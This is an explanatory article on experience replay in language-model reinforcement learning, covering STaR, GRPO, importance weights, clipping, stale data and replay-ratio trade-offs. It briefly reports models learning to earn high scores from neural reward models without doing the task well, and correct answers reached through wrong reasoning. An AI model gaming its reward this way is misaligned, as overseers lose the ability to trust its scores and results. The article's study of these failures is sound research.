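# Experience replay in self-evolving language-model agents: how stored experience is selected, reused and shapes later reasoning

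## How a model learns from its own past attempts

Experience replay is a machine-learning technique in which a system stores records of its actions and their results, and learns from them more than once. Researchers first used it with simulated creatures and game-playing programs, and later with large language models. With language models, the system is usually an agent, which is a model that takes several steps to complete a task, such as solving a mathematics problem, repairing a program or operating a website. A self-evolving agent is one whose own experience repeatedly changes its weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts), memory or tools. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) require that the change persist and aim at better later performance, which rules out a model that merely follows an instruction within one conversation.

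### The basic terms

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task. It includes the prompt, the model's reasoning and actions, any replies from the environment (such as an error message from a program the model ran) and the reward. The reward is a number that scores the attempt. The verifier is the program, model or person that assigns the reward. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the verifier can be a few lines of code that extract the final answer from the model's text, compare it with the correct one and return 1 or 0.

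A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) or action a probability. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, explain how the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, apply to text. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token added. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and training on a trajectory raises or lowers those probabilities.

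Entropy, the sum of −p log p over the possible next tokens, measures how spread out their probabilities are. With natural logarithms, two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. Low entropy means that the model is confident, but it can still be wrong.

Training is on-policy when the trajectories come from the current version of the model, and off-policy when they come from an earlier version or another source. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, class expert demonstrations, the outputs of a stronger teacher model and replayed traces from earlier policies as off-policy. On their account, off-policy data can show the model behaviour that it would not yet produce reliably, while on-policy data corrects it in the situations that its own behaviour leads to.

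Two further terms describe how much the model has changed since it generated a stored trajectory. Staleness is the number of training updates since then. The importance weight is the probability of a stored token or trajectory under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. If a token's probability was 0.2 when the model generated it and is 0.3 now, its importance weight is 1.5.

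### Replay before language models

Lin (1992) coined the term "experience replay" in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, and trained simulated agents to survive in a small world of food, obstacles and moving enemies. The standard algorithms of the time adjusted the agent's neural network once for each experience and then discarded it. Lin thought this wasteful because some experiences are rare and others, such as those that damage the agent, are undesirable to go through again. Lin therefore stored experiences and presented them to the learning algorithm repeatedly, as if they were happening again. This sped up learning because credit for a reward has to pass back through the chain of actions that led to it, and each repetition carries it further.

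Lin attached three conditions to the method, and they still apply. The laws of the environment must not change quickly, or old experience becomes irrelevant or harmful. The agent should replay only actions that its current policy would still take with reasonable probability; for one of the two algorithms Lin tried, a cut-off of 0.2 worked best. The agent should also avoid replaying a single experience too often. Suppose an action brings a heavy penalty 80% of the time and no penalty the other 20%. If the agent avoids the penalty once and trains on that occasion many times, it will come to treat the action as harmless.

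Replay became widely known through the deep Q-network (DQN), a Google DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games from only the screen and the score. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in *From Pixels to Actions* that DQN outperformed earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of 49 games, and that its performance deteriorated severely when the team switched replay off. Replay helped partly because sampling from a large store of past play mixes old moments with new ones. Successive moments of a game look much alike, whereas the usual methods for training neural networks assume independent examples. Replay also lets the network learn from rare events more than once.

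DQN's replay buffer held the latest million transitions, each a single step of play with its outcome. The program made one update on 32 stored transitions for every four new ones, so it used each transition eight times on average, a figure called the replay ratio.

The sampling was uniform, however, so a transition the network could learn nothing more from was replayed as often as an informative one. In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) illustrated the problem with an artificial task in which any wrong move ends the game and the only reward comes after *n* right moves in a row. Random play succeeds once in 2ⁿ tries, so nearly identical failures far outnumber the successes. They instead replayed more surprising transitions more often, measuring surprise by the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the network's predicted value for a step and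 its revised estimate based on what came next. On Atari, this beat uniform replay in 41 of 49 games.

Choosing strictly by surprise made the program replay a small set of transitions until it overfitted to them, so Schaul and colleagues gave every transition some chance of selection. Uneven sampling also biases what the network learns, and they corrected for this by giving over-sampled transitions less weight in each update. They treated what to store and what to replay as separate questions and addressed only the second. Work on language models has since taken up both, using other measures of a trajectory's worth.

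### STaR: keep the correct solutions and train on them

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built an early loop of this kind for a language model in *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner). They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning and an answer for every question in a training set. They kept the solutions whose final answer matched the known one and fine-tuned GPT-J on them. The fine-tuned model then wrote solutions for the next round, and they repeated the process until progress levelled off. To avoid overfitting, they fine-tuned the original GPT-J in each round rather than the latest version.

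The plain loop stalled because questions the model never got right added nothing to its training. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a step called rationalization. For each failed question, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and stored the reasoning without the hint, as though the model had found it unaided. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, this step raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. GPT-3, about 30 times larger and fine-tuned to give answers directly, scored 73.0%. On grade-school mathematics problems, the full method reached only 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for GPT-J fine-tuned to answer directly, and rationalization made little difference.

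STaR filters reasoning only by its final answer. With five choices per question, a guess is right about 20% of the time, so some of the stored reasoning was bound to be bad. In *ExGRPO*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2025) use the term "lucky hits" for trajectories that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more randomly to collect more solutions, more of the correct answers came with incorrect reasoning, and the resulting models were worse than those from the plain loop. In arithmetic, the written working turned into nonsense.

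### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

STaR discards every failed attempt. Zelikman and colleagues noted that this amounts to a crude form of reinforcement learning, in which correct attempts get a reward of 1 and become more likely, while wrong attempts get 0 and have no effect on the model. Subtracting a baseline from the rewards gives wrong attempts negative scores, so training can also make them less likely.

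Since about 2024, the main approach has been reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Tulu 3*, a project on openly documented training methods, gave it this name (*Tulu 3*, 2024). Earlier reinforcement learning for language models had relied on a reward model, a second neural network that learns to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a simple check, such as whether the answer matches the correct one or whether the response obeys a stated constraint, and described the method as a simplified form of methods like STaR.

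The most common algorithm for the purpose is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, gets its baseline from another network, typically about as large as the model itself, that learns to predict the reward to come. GRPO does without that network. It has the model attempt the same question several times and uses the average reward of the group as the baseline. The advantage of attempt *i*, meaning how much better or worse it did than the baseline for its question, is

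advantage of *i* = (reward of *i* − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If a model attempts a question 8 times and answers correctly twice, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the two correct attempts and lowers that of every token in the other six. In the basic form of GRPO, all tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so a bad step in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the good steps around it.

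A correct attempt gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer. If only 1 of the 8 attempts had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65. Some later variants don't divide by the standard deviation. One of them, Dr. GRPO, omits this step to reduce bias, according to the summary in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Without the division, the advantages in the worked example would be +0.75 and −0.25.

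If all 8 attempts are correct, or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. As *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the only remaining influence on the weights is a separate penalty that keeps the model close to a reference version of itself. This happens often with hard questions. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem will fail all 8 attempts about 66% of the time, and all 16 attempts in a larger group about 44% of the time. Larger groups help but take more computation. A common alternative is to drop the groups with zero advantage and keep sampling until the batch is full of groups that contain both correct and wrong attempts.

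During the update, GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by its importance weight. To keep a single batch from moving the model too far, it also clips the weight, which removes the incentive to push a token's probability much beyond a set band around its old value.

DeepSeek applied this method on a large scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a version named R1-Zero, it skipped fine-tuning on example solutions and relied on two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for setting out the reasoning in the required format. The model's average single-attempt score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to earn high scores from them without doing the task well.

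DeepSeek's handling of experience in that run was typical of the field. The model produced 8,192 attempts at a time, 16 per question, and DeepSeek split these at random into 16 batches and trained the model on each batch once. By the last batch, the model had been updated 15 times since it wrote the attempts, so even this "on-policy" training used slightly stale data. DeepSeek did not use the attempts again. Yang and colleagues call current reinforcement learning for language models "overwhelmingly on-policy", meaning that it uses fresh attempts for a few updates and then discards them.

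### The loop in seven steps

One loop can describe DQN, STaR and GRPO, which look rather different, as well as agents that keep written notes.

1. Attempt. The model works on a task and leaves a trajectory.
2. Score. The verifier assigns a reward.
3. Filter. The system drops trajectories that it should not learn from. STaR drops all wrong answers, while many GRPO systems drop whole groups in which every attempt had the same reward.
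4. Store. The remaining trajectories go into a replay buffer for training, or into an experience memory, a store that the agent reads in its prompt. The system may keep them whole or reduce them to a distilled lesson, which is a short rule, strategy or skill.
5. Select. The system picks what to use now: at random, by surprise, by how recent it is, or by its likeness to the task at hand.
6. Reuse. The selected material enters a training batch or a prompt. In training, the replay share is the fraction of the batch that comes from the buffer and not from fresh attempts.
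7. Discard. Old material makes way for new. DQN let its oldest transitions drop out of the buffer, and Zhan and colleagues retire any question that the model has come to solve on every attempt.

Strict on-policy training follows this same loop but stores experiences for almost no time. However long experiences are stored, reusing them changes the model that makes the next attempts, so choices at steps 3 to 5 affect both what the model learns from its current experiences and which experiences exist later.

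### Through the weights or through the prompt

Stored experience can affect an agent's later reasoning by changing either its underlying model or its context. Gao and colleagues define context as the agent's prompt and memory. In their definition, the agent's policy, which determines what it does next, depends on both the model and the context.

Suppose an agent repairing a program finds that its tests run only from the top-level folder. Training the model on the successful trajectory makes the tokens that led to that folder slightly more probable, but nobody can point to where the weights store the lesson. The agent can instead write "run the tests from the top-level folder" in a file and read it at the start of the next job. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, and deleting the line removes the lesson.

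These routes can also be combined. In internalization, a model may read a lesson while it makes an attempt, then train on that attempt with the lesson removed from the prompt, until it behaves as if the lesson were still there. STaR's rationalization was a small early example, with the correct answer serving as the lesson.

### Four positions and what divides them

Researchers disagree about whether and how to reuse past attempts. Some favor training only on fresh attempts, because these match the current model and a language model can produce them fairly easily compared with, say, a robot. Supporters of replay in training reply that generating attempts still takes a lot of computing, and Zhan and colleagues add that discarding a trajectory after one update also loses the chance to learn from earlier successes. Others would keep experience as text that the agent reads, with no training at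 all. Still others think the store and the model should change in response to each other.

Much of the debate is about which experience to keep, since a correct answer can come from unsound reasoning and a failure may hold the more useful lesson. A related worry is that reuse strengthens early errors and habits, as with Lin's agent that once escaped a penalty. Zhan and colleagues describe a "snowball effect" in which repeatedly replaying lucky hits leads to systematic mistakes. Researchers also disagree about whether the loop gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. They usually study this question using pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. The remaining safety question is whether a model that was careful at the outset stays careful after learning from a long record of its own successes, when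 the verifier rewarded only the finished task.

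## The case for training only on fresh attempts

The case for discarding attempts after a few updates is that training aims to raise the current model's average reward, and attempts from that model can be used to estimate how to do so without any correction. A store of old attempts contains many mistakes that the model may have stopped making and none of its newest mistakes. Baroian and Berger (2026) add in *Prompt Replay* that stored answers come from earlier, less capable versions of the model, so replaying them adds noise.

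### Why old attempts need correcting

Suppose a model can answer a question using method A, which succeeds 30% of the time, or method B, which succeeds 60% of the time. When it generated the stored attempts, it chose A 80% of the time, so their average reward is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36. It now chooses B 80% of the time, so its true average is 0.54. Method B looks far better than average against the old baseline of 0.36, but it is only slightly better than the current average, so training pushes towards B harder than it should.

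Importance weights remove this bias but add variance. The model is now a quarter as likely to choose A as before and four times as likely to choose B, so each A attempt gets a weight of 0.25 and each B attempt a weight of 4. The weighted average is then 0.54, the correct value. But if the store holds ten attempts, the two that used B now have 80% of the total weight, so a lucky or unlucky result in either of them shifts the whole estimate.

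### Why the correction fails on long texts

The importance weight of a whole attempt is the product of the weights of its tokens, so small changes in token probabilities compound over a long answer. If every token in a 1,000-token answer has become 1% more probable, the weight of the answer is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and if every token has become 1% less probable, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The first answer would count about 500 million times as much as the second, although the probability of each token changed by only 1%.

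In practice some tokens become more likely and others less likely, so the changes partly cancel, but the noise still compounds. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* that if the token weights vary independently with variance *v*, the variance of their product over *H* tokens is (1 + *v*)^*H* − 1. When a token's weight typically differs from 1 by 10%, *v* is 0.01, and the variance over 1,000 tokens is again about 21,000. A common rule of thumb divides the number of weighted samples by one plus this variance. By that rule, matching one fresh attempt would take about 21,000 stale ones.

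GRPO avoids the explosion by weighting each token only by its own ratio. This keeps the variance low but does not account for whether the current model would have written the preceding text, so the estimate is biased. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) uses the geometric mean of the ratios in the attempt, which also gives a biased estimate. Zhang, Ye and colleagues propose CTPO, which multiplies the ratios only up to the token being weighted, since later text does not affect how the model reached that token. The table gives the weights for a 1,000-token answer in which every ratio is 1.01.

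| Method | Weight on token 100 | Weight on token 1,000 | Biased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product over the whole attempt | 21,000 | 21,000 | No |
| Token's own ratio (GRPO) | 1.01 | 1.01 | Yes |
| Geometric mean over the attempt (GSPO) | 1.01 | 1.01 | Yes |
| Product up to the token (CTPO) | 2.7 | 21,000 | No |

CTPO had the best average score of the three practical methods on competition mathematics, with models of 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. But it still gives very large weights late in a long answer and relies on clipping to limit them.

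### What clipping does

GRPO's clipping rule depends on whether an attempt did better or worse than its group's average. With the usual setting of 0.2, a token in a better-than-average attempt stops contributing to the update once its probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value, and a token in a worse-than-average attempt stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.8 times its old value. A token whose probability has moved in the opposite direction still contributes, because the update would move it back toward its old value.

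In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the importance weight and the clipping one at a time. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and made two updates per batch. Training remained stable and did only slightly worse without the importance weight, but it became unstable without clipping. When the data are only about one update old, most of the stability therefore comes from clipping and very little from the importance weight.

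Clipping introduces its own bias because it affects some tokens more than others. If a token's probability rises by 0.05, from 0.90 to 0.95, the ratio of new to old probability is 1.06. The same rise from 0.05 to 0.10 gives a ratio of 2, which is well outside the band. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) derives the general result that less probable tokens have more variable ratios and are clipped more often. These are often the tokens at which the model chooses between lines of reasoning, so clipping can remove the most informative part of an attempt.

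Clipping also has no effect on the first update after generation, because every ratio is then exactly 1. Zhang, Kim and colleagues found that GRPO with a single update per batch, the purest form of fresh-only training, improved at first and then collapsed in runs of 800 steps. Fresh data therefore does not guarantee stability. Their method, which skips attempts to which the model already gives an average token probability above about 0.86, stayed stable in the same test.

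### Prosperity before collapse

Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) test the effect of old data most directly in *Prosperity before Collapse*. They held each batch of attempts in a buffer for a fixed number of model updates (0, 32, 64, 128 or 256) before training on it. They used every attempt exactly once to separate the effect of the data's age from that of repetition. Even the "0" setting had a staleness of 0 to 3 updates, because each batch supplied the data for four updates.

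With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, GRPO learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy as staleness rose. At a staleness of 256, it lost accuracy on all six models tested. The table gives average scores, in percent, on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, fresh | GRPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
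| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

Zheng and colleagues then turned clipping off. Training on old data worked much better for a while, sometimes as well as training on fresh data, and then collapsed. They concluded that the old attempts still held enough information and that clipping had been discarding it. On the 32-billion-parameter model, GRPO clipped 1.22% of tokens with old data and 0.05% with fresh data. The clipped tokens tended to have high entropy, and many were words that open or connect steps of reasoning, such as "First", "Thus" and "verify".

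M2PO (Second-Moment Trust Policy Optimization) limits the average drift of a batch rather than the drift of each token. For each token that clipping might affect, it squares the logarithm of the importance weight, then removes the tokens with the largest values until the average of the rest falls to 0.04. For example, a token with an importance weight of 1.3 has a squared logarithm of 0.07. GRPO would clip it, but M2PO keeps it if most of the batch has moved less. M2PO cut the share of removed tokens on the 32-billion-parameter model to 0.06%.

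M2PO on old data beat GRPO on fresh data for five of the six models, but that comparison changes both the algorithm and the age of the data. A later paper, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), reports a method that beat M2PO by 1.4 points in a highly off-policy setting. Papers also differ on why stale data does damage. *BAPO* (2025) found that entropy falls faster as staleness rises, so the model explores less, while *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the failure to drift in the later parts of below-average attempts.

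Collapse can also take a long time to appear. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning rate (the size of each update) and the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates attempts. For two small Llama models, the product of these two numbers separated stable runs from unstable ones, so doubling the interval halved the highest safe learning rate. With a refresh every 32 updates, a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ led to collapse after 320 updates, while a rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸ survived for about 1,400. Among the runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate doubled the time to collapse. A rising score early in training is therefore poor evidence that a given level of staleness is safe.

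These runs collapsed even though they used clipping and a staleness far below 256, whereas clipped GRPO only lost accuracy in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. Both groups trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so how stale the data can be without disrupting training must depend heavily on the rest of the set-up.

### Asynchronous systems already use old data

Strictly fresh training is slow because every batch must wait for its longest attempt. Zheng and colleagues point out that a single software-repair run can take more than 100 minutes. To avoid this wait, asynchronous systems generate attempts on some processors while training on others, so the policy has usually changed by the time an attempt reaches the trainer. Generation and training software can also assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. For reasons like these, *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* describes practical training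 as inherently off-policy, even when developers call it on-policy.

In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (September 2026), Li, Ling and colleagues measured where the delay arises. They divided it into generation staleness, which builds up while the model is writing, and waiting staleness, which builds up after a finished attempt joins the queue for training. Suppose a model writes half of an answer with version 100 of its weights and half with version 102. The trainer has reached version 104 when the answer is complete and version 109 when it trains on the answer. The two halves are 4 and 2 versions old at completion, so generation staleness is their average, 3. Waiting staleness is the 5 versions from 104 to 109, and the total is 8.

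When generation outpaced training, the queue and waiting staleness both grew, while generation staleness stayed fairly steady. The extra waiting has no benefit, since a longer queue doesn't help a trainer that is already busy. Li and colleagues' method, PACE, discards roughly the share of attempts by which the queue exceeds a target size. When choosing what to discard, it counts waiting staleness in full but discounts generation staleness if the current model still gives the text similar probabilities. Judging attempts by age alone would penalize long answers, which tend to belong to harder problems.

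They compared the methods on six mathematics benchmarks, taking each method's best average within 300 training steps.

| Method | Answering directly (%) | Using code over several turns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.07 | 45.06 |
| Asynchronous, unfiltered | 36.34 | 29.24 |
| Asynchronous with M2PO | 38.82 | 39.07 |
| Asynchronous with PACE | 41.29 | 47.91 |

Stale data lowered scores by about 5 points when the model answered directly and about 16 when it ran code along the way, so old data seem to hurt agents more. M2PO recovered only part of the loss here, which is a reason for caution about the results Zheng and colleagues reported for it. But PACE matched or beat synchronous training while using somewhat old data. In a timing test on six processors, a step took 97 seconds with synchronous training, 26 with unfiltered asynchronous training and 28 with PACE. These results favour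 keeping data fairly fresh, but give little reason to slow training down to keep them perfectly fresh.

### Reusing the question and discarding the answers

Baroian and Berger's Prompt Replay is a compromise that stores questions without the model's answers and has the current model attempt them again. The stored questions need no importance weights because the model did not write them.

The method favours questions that the model gets right about half the time. If a share *p* of the attempts at a question succeed, the strength of the training signal is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at *p* = 0.5. After each training step, the system stores questions with a success rate between 25% and 75%. It waits 10 steps before reusing a question, reuses it at most 15 times, and fills up to three-quarters of a batch from the store. The rest of the batch comes from the full dataset, so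 that the model doesn't forget easy questions and still sees some hard ones.

On Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, Prompt Replay wasted fewer attempts on questions the model could not solve, and accuracy rose faster at first before levelling off and converging with the baseline. In two of the three experiments, the baseline ran for longer and levelled off about 2 points higher. Baroian and Berger suspect that they reused questions too aggressively, but they ran each configuration only once and could not test many settings. Their attempt to tune the method on a Qwen2.5 mathematics model failed because training on the same 32 questions at every step did as well as training on all 13,000. Earlier research had found that Qwen2.5 models can improve even with random rewards, so they discarded those tests.

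*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same principle to harder questions. Its buffer holds questions on which the model's average reward is below a threshold and removes each one once the average reaches that threshold. Both methods still have to generate new answers, the work that replaying whole attempts is meant to reduce.

### Training on old attempts without importance weights

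In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) challenge the premise that old attempts must be made to look fresh. Their method, OAPL (Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy), starts from a different goal: maximize reward while staying close to the policy that generated the data. That problem has a known solution, in which each answer's probability should change by an amount that depends on its reward. OAPL trains the model towards that amount by minimizing, over all attempts,

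[β × ln(current probability ÷ old probability) − (reward − *V*)]²

Here β sets how strongly the model must stay close to the old policy. *V* is a baseline for the question, equal to β × ln(average of e^(reward ÷ β)), where the average is over the group of attempts.

For a question with 2 correct attempts out of 8 and β = 1, the baseline *V* is 0.36. The target for a correct answer is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, which makes it e^0.64 = 1.9 times as probable as before. The target for a wrong answer is −0.36, which makes it 0.7 times as probable. The loss is zero once an answer reaches its target. If the model overshoots, the loss, unlike clipping, moves the answer's probability back toward the target.

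The loss still includes the ratio of probabilities, but as a logarithm instead of an importance weight that multiplies the update. In the earlier example, the two answers' weights of 21,000 and 0.00004 become about +10 and −10. In theory, the same policy minimizes the loss no matter which policy supplied the attempts, so the method doesn't need to correct for their origin.

Ritter and colleagues tested OAPL on competition mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, refreshing the generating policy only every 50 updates. OAPL beat GRPO with importance weights on all three benchmarks, although GRPO's data were at most one update old. Training also remained stable when they refreshed the policy every 100 updates. For programming, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model in two rounds with a lag of about 400 updates. This model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which was trained from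 the same starting point with a version of GRPO. It used about 200,000 attempts, compared with DeepCoder's 650,000. However, they reported the best of four checkpoints, and they could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score, so they compared OAPL with the lower score they measured themselves.

The theory doesn't fully describe OAPL in practice either, because OAPL uses one value of β for the baseline and a smaller one in the rest of the loss. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) argues that objectives of this kind lead to a different policy from the one in the textbook derivation, and proposes a variant that is more stable than OAPL at larger lags.

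OAPL weakens the claim that training must be on-policy, but it keeps no long-term store. It empties its buffer each time it refreshes the generating policy, because the baseline is valid only for attempts from a single policy. The experiments did not test the harder case of a buffer that mixes attempts from many past versions of the model.

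## The case for replaying stored attempts in training

Replaying stored attempts reduces the compute needed for each training update. Generating an attempt usually takes more compute than training on it, so a system that trains on each attempt only once uses most of its compute to generate data that it then discards. Mixing attempts from many past versions of a model makes each update less accurate, but with a fixed amount of compute, the additional updates may more than make up for the lost accuracy.

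### What an attempt costs

A language model generates an answer one token at a time, whereas training can process all the tokens of a finished answer together. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that in GRPO training of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 32 processors, generation took about 70% of each step, the training phase took 21–23%, and scoring the answers took most of the rest.

The share of training time spent generating attempts varies. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90%. Their own figures were lower, at 49% of step time with fairly short answers and 58% with longer reasoning. The argument that replay saves time is therefore strongest for models that reason at length and for agents that take many steps. Yang and colleagues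 say generation takes few resources compared with the environment interactions of older reinforcement learning, but the case for replay depends on how generation compares with a training update.

### A buffer between workers and trainers

*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* (Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues, 2026) studies when reusing attempts is worthwhile. The blog post *RL Experience Replay* (2026) explains the set-up and mathematics. In the paper's asynchronous system, some processors (workers) generate attempts while the rest (trainers) update the model. Without a buffer, the trainers use each attempt once. If generating an attempt takes *m* times as much processor time as training on it, the system needs *m* workers per trainer to keep all the processors busy.

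Workers keep adding attempts to a buffer, which drops the oldest ones when it is full. Trainers sample from the buffer at random without removing anything, so they do not have to wait for new attempts and the system can run with fewer workers.

Suppose there are eight processors and *m* is 3. Without a buffer, the balanced split is six workers and two trainers. Arnal and colleagues compared this split with five workers and three trainers. With the second split, the trainers make 50% more updates and the workers produce 17% fewer attempts, so the system uses each attempt 1.8 times on average. If the training for one update takes one unit of compute, the total compute per update falls from 1 + 3 = 4 units to 1 + 5/3 = 2.67, a third less.

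Replaying stored attempts saves compute, but the attempts become staler because they wait longer in the buffer, and repeating them means each batch contains less new information. The best design balances compute use, staleness and diversity.

### Deriving the best replay ratio

Let the workers add *R* new attempts per update to a buffer of *N*, from which the trainers draw a batch of *B*. The replay ratio is then *y* = *B*/*R*, and the staleness horizon, the number of updates for which an attempt stays in the buffer, is *x* = *N*/*R*. If training on one attempt costs 1, each update costs

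*B* + *mR*

The variance of an update, which measures its noise, is proportional to

σ²(*x*) × (1/*B* + 1/*N* + *c*/*R*)

Here σ²(*x*) is the variance that a single attempt contributes, which rises with staleness. 1/*B* shrinks with larger batches, and 1/*N* shrinks with a larger buffer. The constant *c* measures the correlation between stored attempts, which arises because training on one attempt changes the model that writes later ones.

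When the learning rate is small, noise averages out over many updates, so one update with half the variance does the work of two. The compute needed for a given amount of progress is then proportional to the cost of an update multiplied by its variance. Substituting *B* = *yR* and *N* = *xR* makes *R* cancel, and dividing by the constant *m* leaves the quantity to minimize:

*J* = σ²(*x*) × (1 + *y*/*m*) × (1/*y* + 1/*x* + *c*)

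Multiplying out the brackets leaves only two terms that depend on *y*. One is 1/*y*, which falls with more reuse, and the other is (*c* + 1/*x*) × *y*/*m*, which rises. Their sum is smallest where its derivative, −1/*y*² + (*c* + 1/*x*)/*m*, equals zero, which gives

*y* = √(*m* / (*c* + 1/*x*))

For example, if *m* = 4, *c* = 0.15 and *x* = 10, then *c* + 1/*x* is 0.25 and the best replay ratio is √(4/0.25) = 4. The table leaves out σ²(*x*), which is the same in every row.

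| Uses per attempt (*y*) | Cost factor (1 + *y*/4) | Noise factor (1/*y* + 0.25) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 0.375 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 5.00 | 0.31 | 1.56 |

Using each attempt four times cuts the compute by 36%, but using it twice achieves more than three-quarters of that saving. At 16 uses the saving disappears, because further passes over the same attempts take training time and barely reduce the noise.

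The saving also depends on how much compute generation takes relative to training. With the same *c* and *x*, if generation takes nine times as much compute as training, the best ratio is 6 and the saving is 50%. If the two take the same amount, the best ratio is 2 and the saving is 10%.

These comparisons fix the staleness horizon at 10 updates, so even the first row uses a buffer and some stale data. The best horizon depends on how quickly old attempts become noisy. With *m* = 4 and *c* = 0.15, a horizon of 10 is best if the variance doubles each time the horizon grows 32-fold. If the variance doubles each time the horizon grows fourfold, the best horizon is just under 2 updates and the best replay ratio is about 2.3. A system that trains on long texts, where small changes in the model compound, could well be closer to the second case.

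The theory also handles bias less well than noise. It requires the product of the staleness horizon and the learning rate to stay below a limit, and then lets the learning rate shrink towards zero. Song and colleagues found that a similar product separated stable runs from collapsing ones. The formula therefore gives the most efficient amount of reuse for a run that is already stable, but a developer can't use it to predict whether a particular run will be stable.

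### What the experiments found

Arnal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Training with a well-chosen buffer reached the same accuracy as training without one, with up to about 40% less compute. The model usually learned slightly less from each update, as the theory predicts, but the compute saved on each update made up for it.

Larger buffers made learning slower and steadier, and sometimes led to a higher peak. *RL Experience Replay* attributes this to older attempts keeping the model from fitting too closely to its latest output, which delayed or prevented collapse. Replay also preserved entropy and raised pass@k for *k* above 1 more than it raised pass@1, though that alone doesn't show that the model gained new abilities.

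Old data steadied these runs, while stale data has made other runs collapse, perhaps because the mix of old and recent attempts differed. Zheng and colleagues delayed every attempt by a fixed number of updates, so in their stalest runs the model never trained on its recent attempts. Arnal and colleagues' buffer always contained some recent attempts, and training on these could correct the model's newest mistakes.

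*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) suggests that how a system mixes old and new attempts matters. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, plain GRPO averaged 27.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, while drawing uniformly from one pool of fresh and stored attempts averaged 26.9%. The paper's own method, which scored 29.4%, kept every fresh attempt in the batch, added half as many stored ones, and discarded any more than 10 steps old. It also chose stored attempts by a different rule, and scores varied by about 2 points between runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. At 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, the gain over GRPO was about 0.6 points.

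Arnal and colleagues' buffer resembles the single pool that did slightly worse in Yoo and colleagues' study, but the two studies measured different things. Yoo and colleagues generated as many fresh attempts with replay as without it, so replay added training work without reducing generation. Replay can make each update slightly less effective and still improve results per unit of compute if the system generates fewer fresh attempts.

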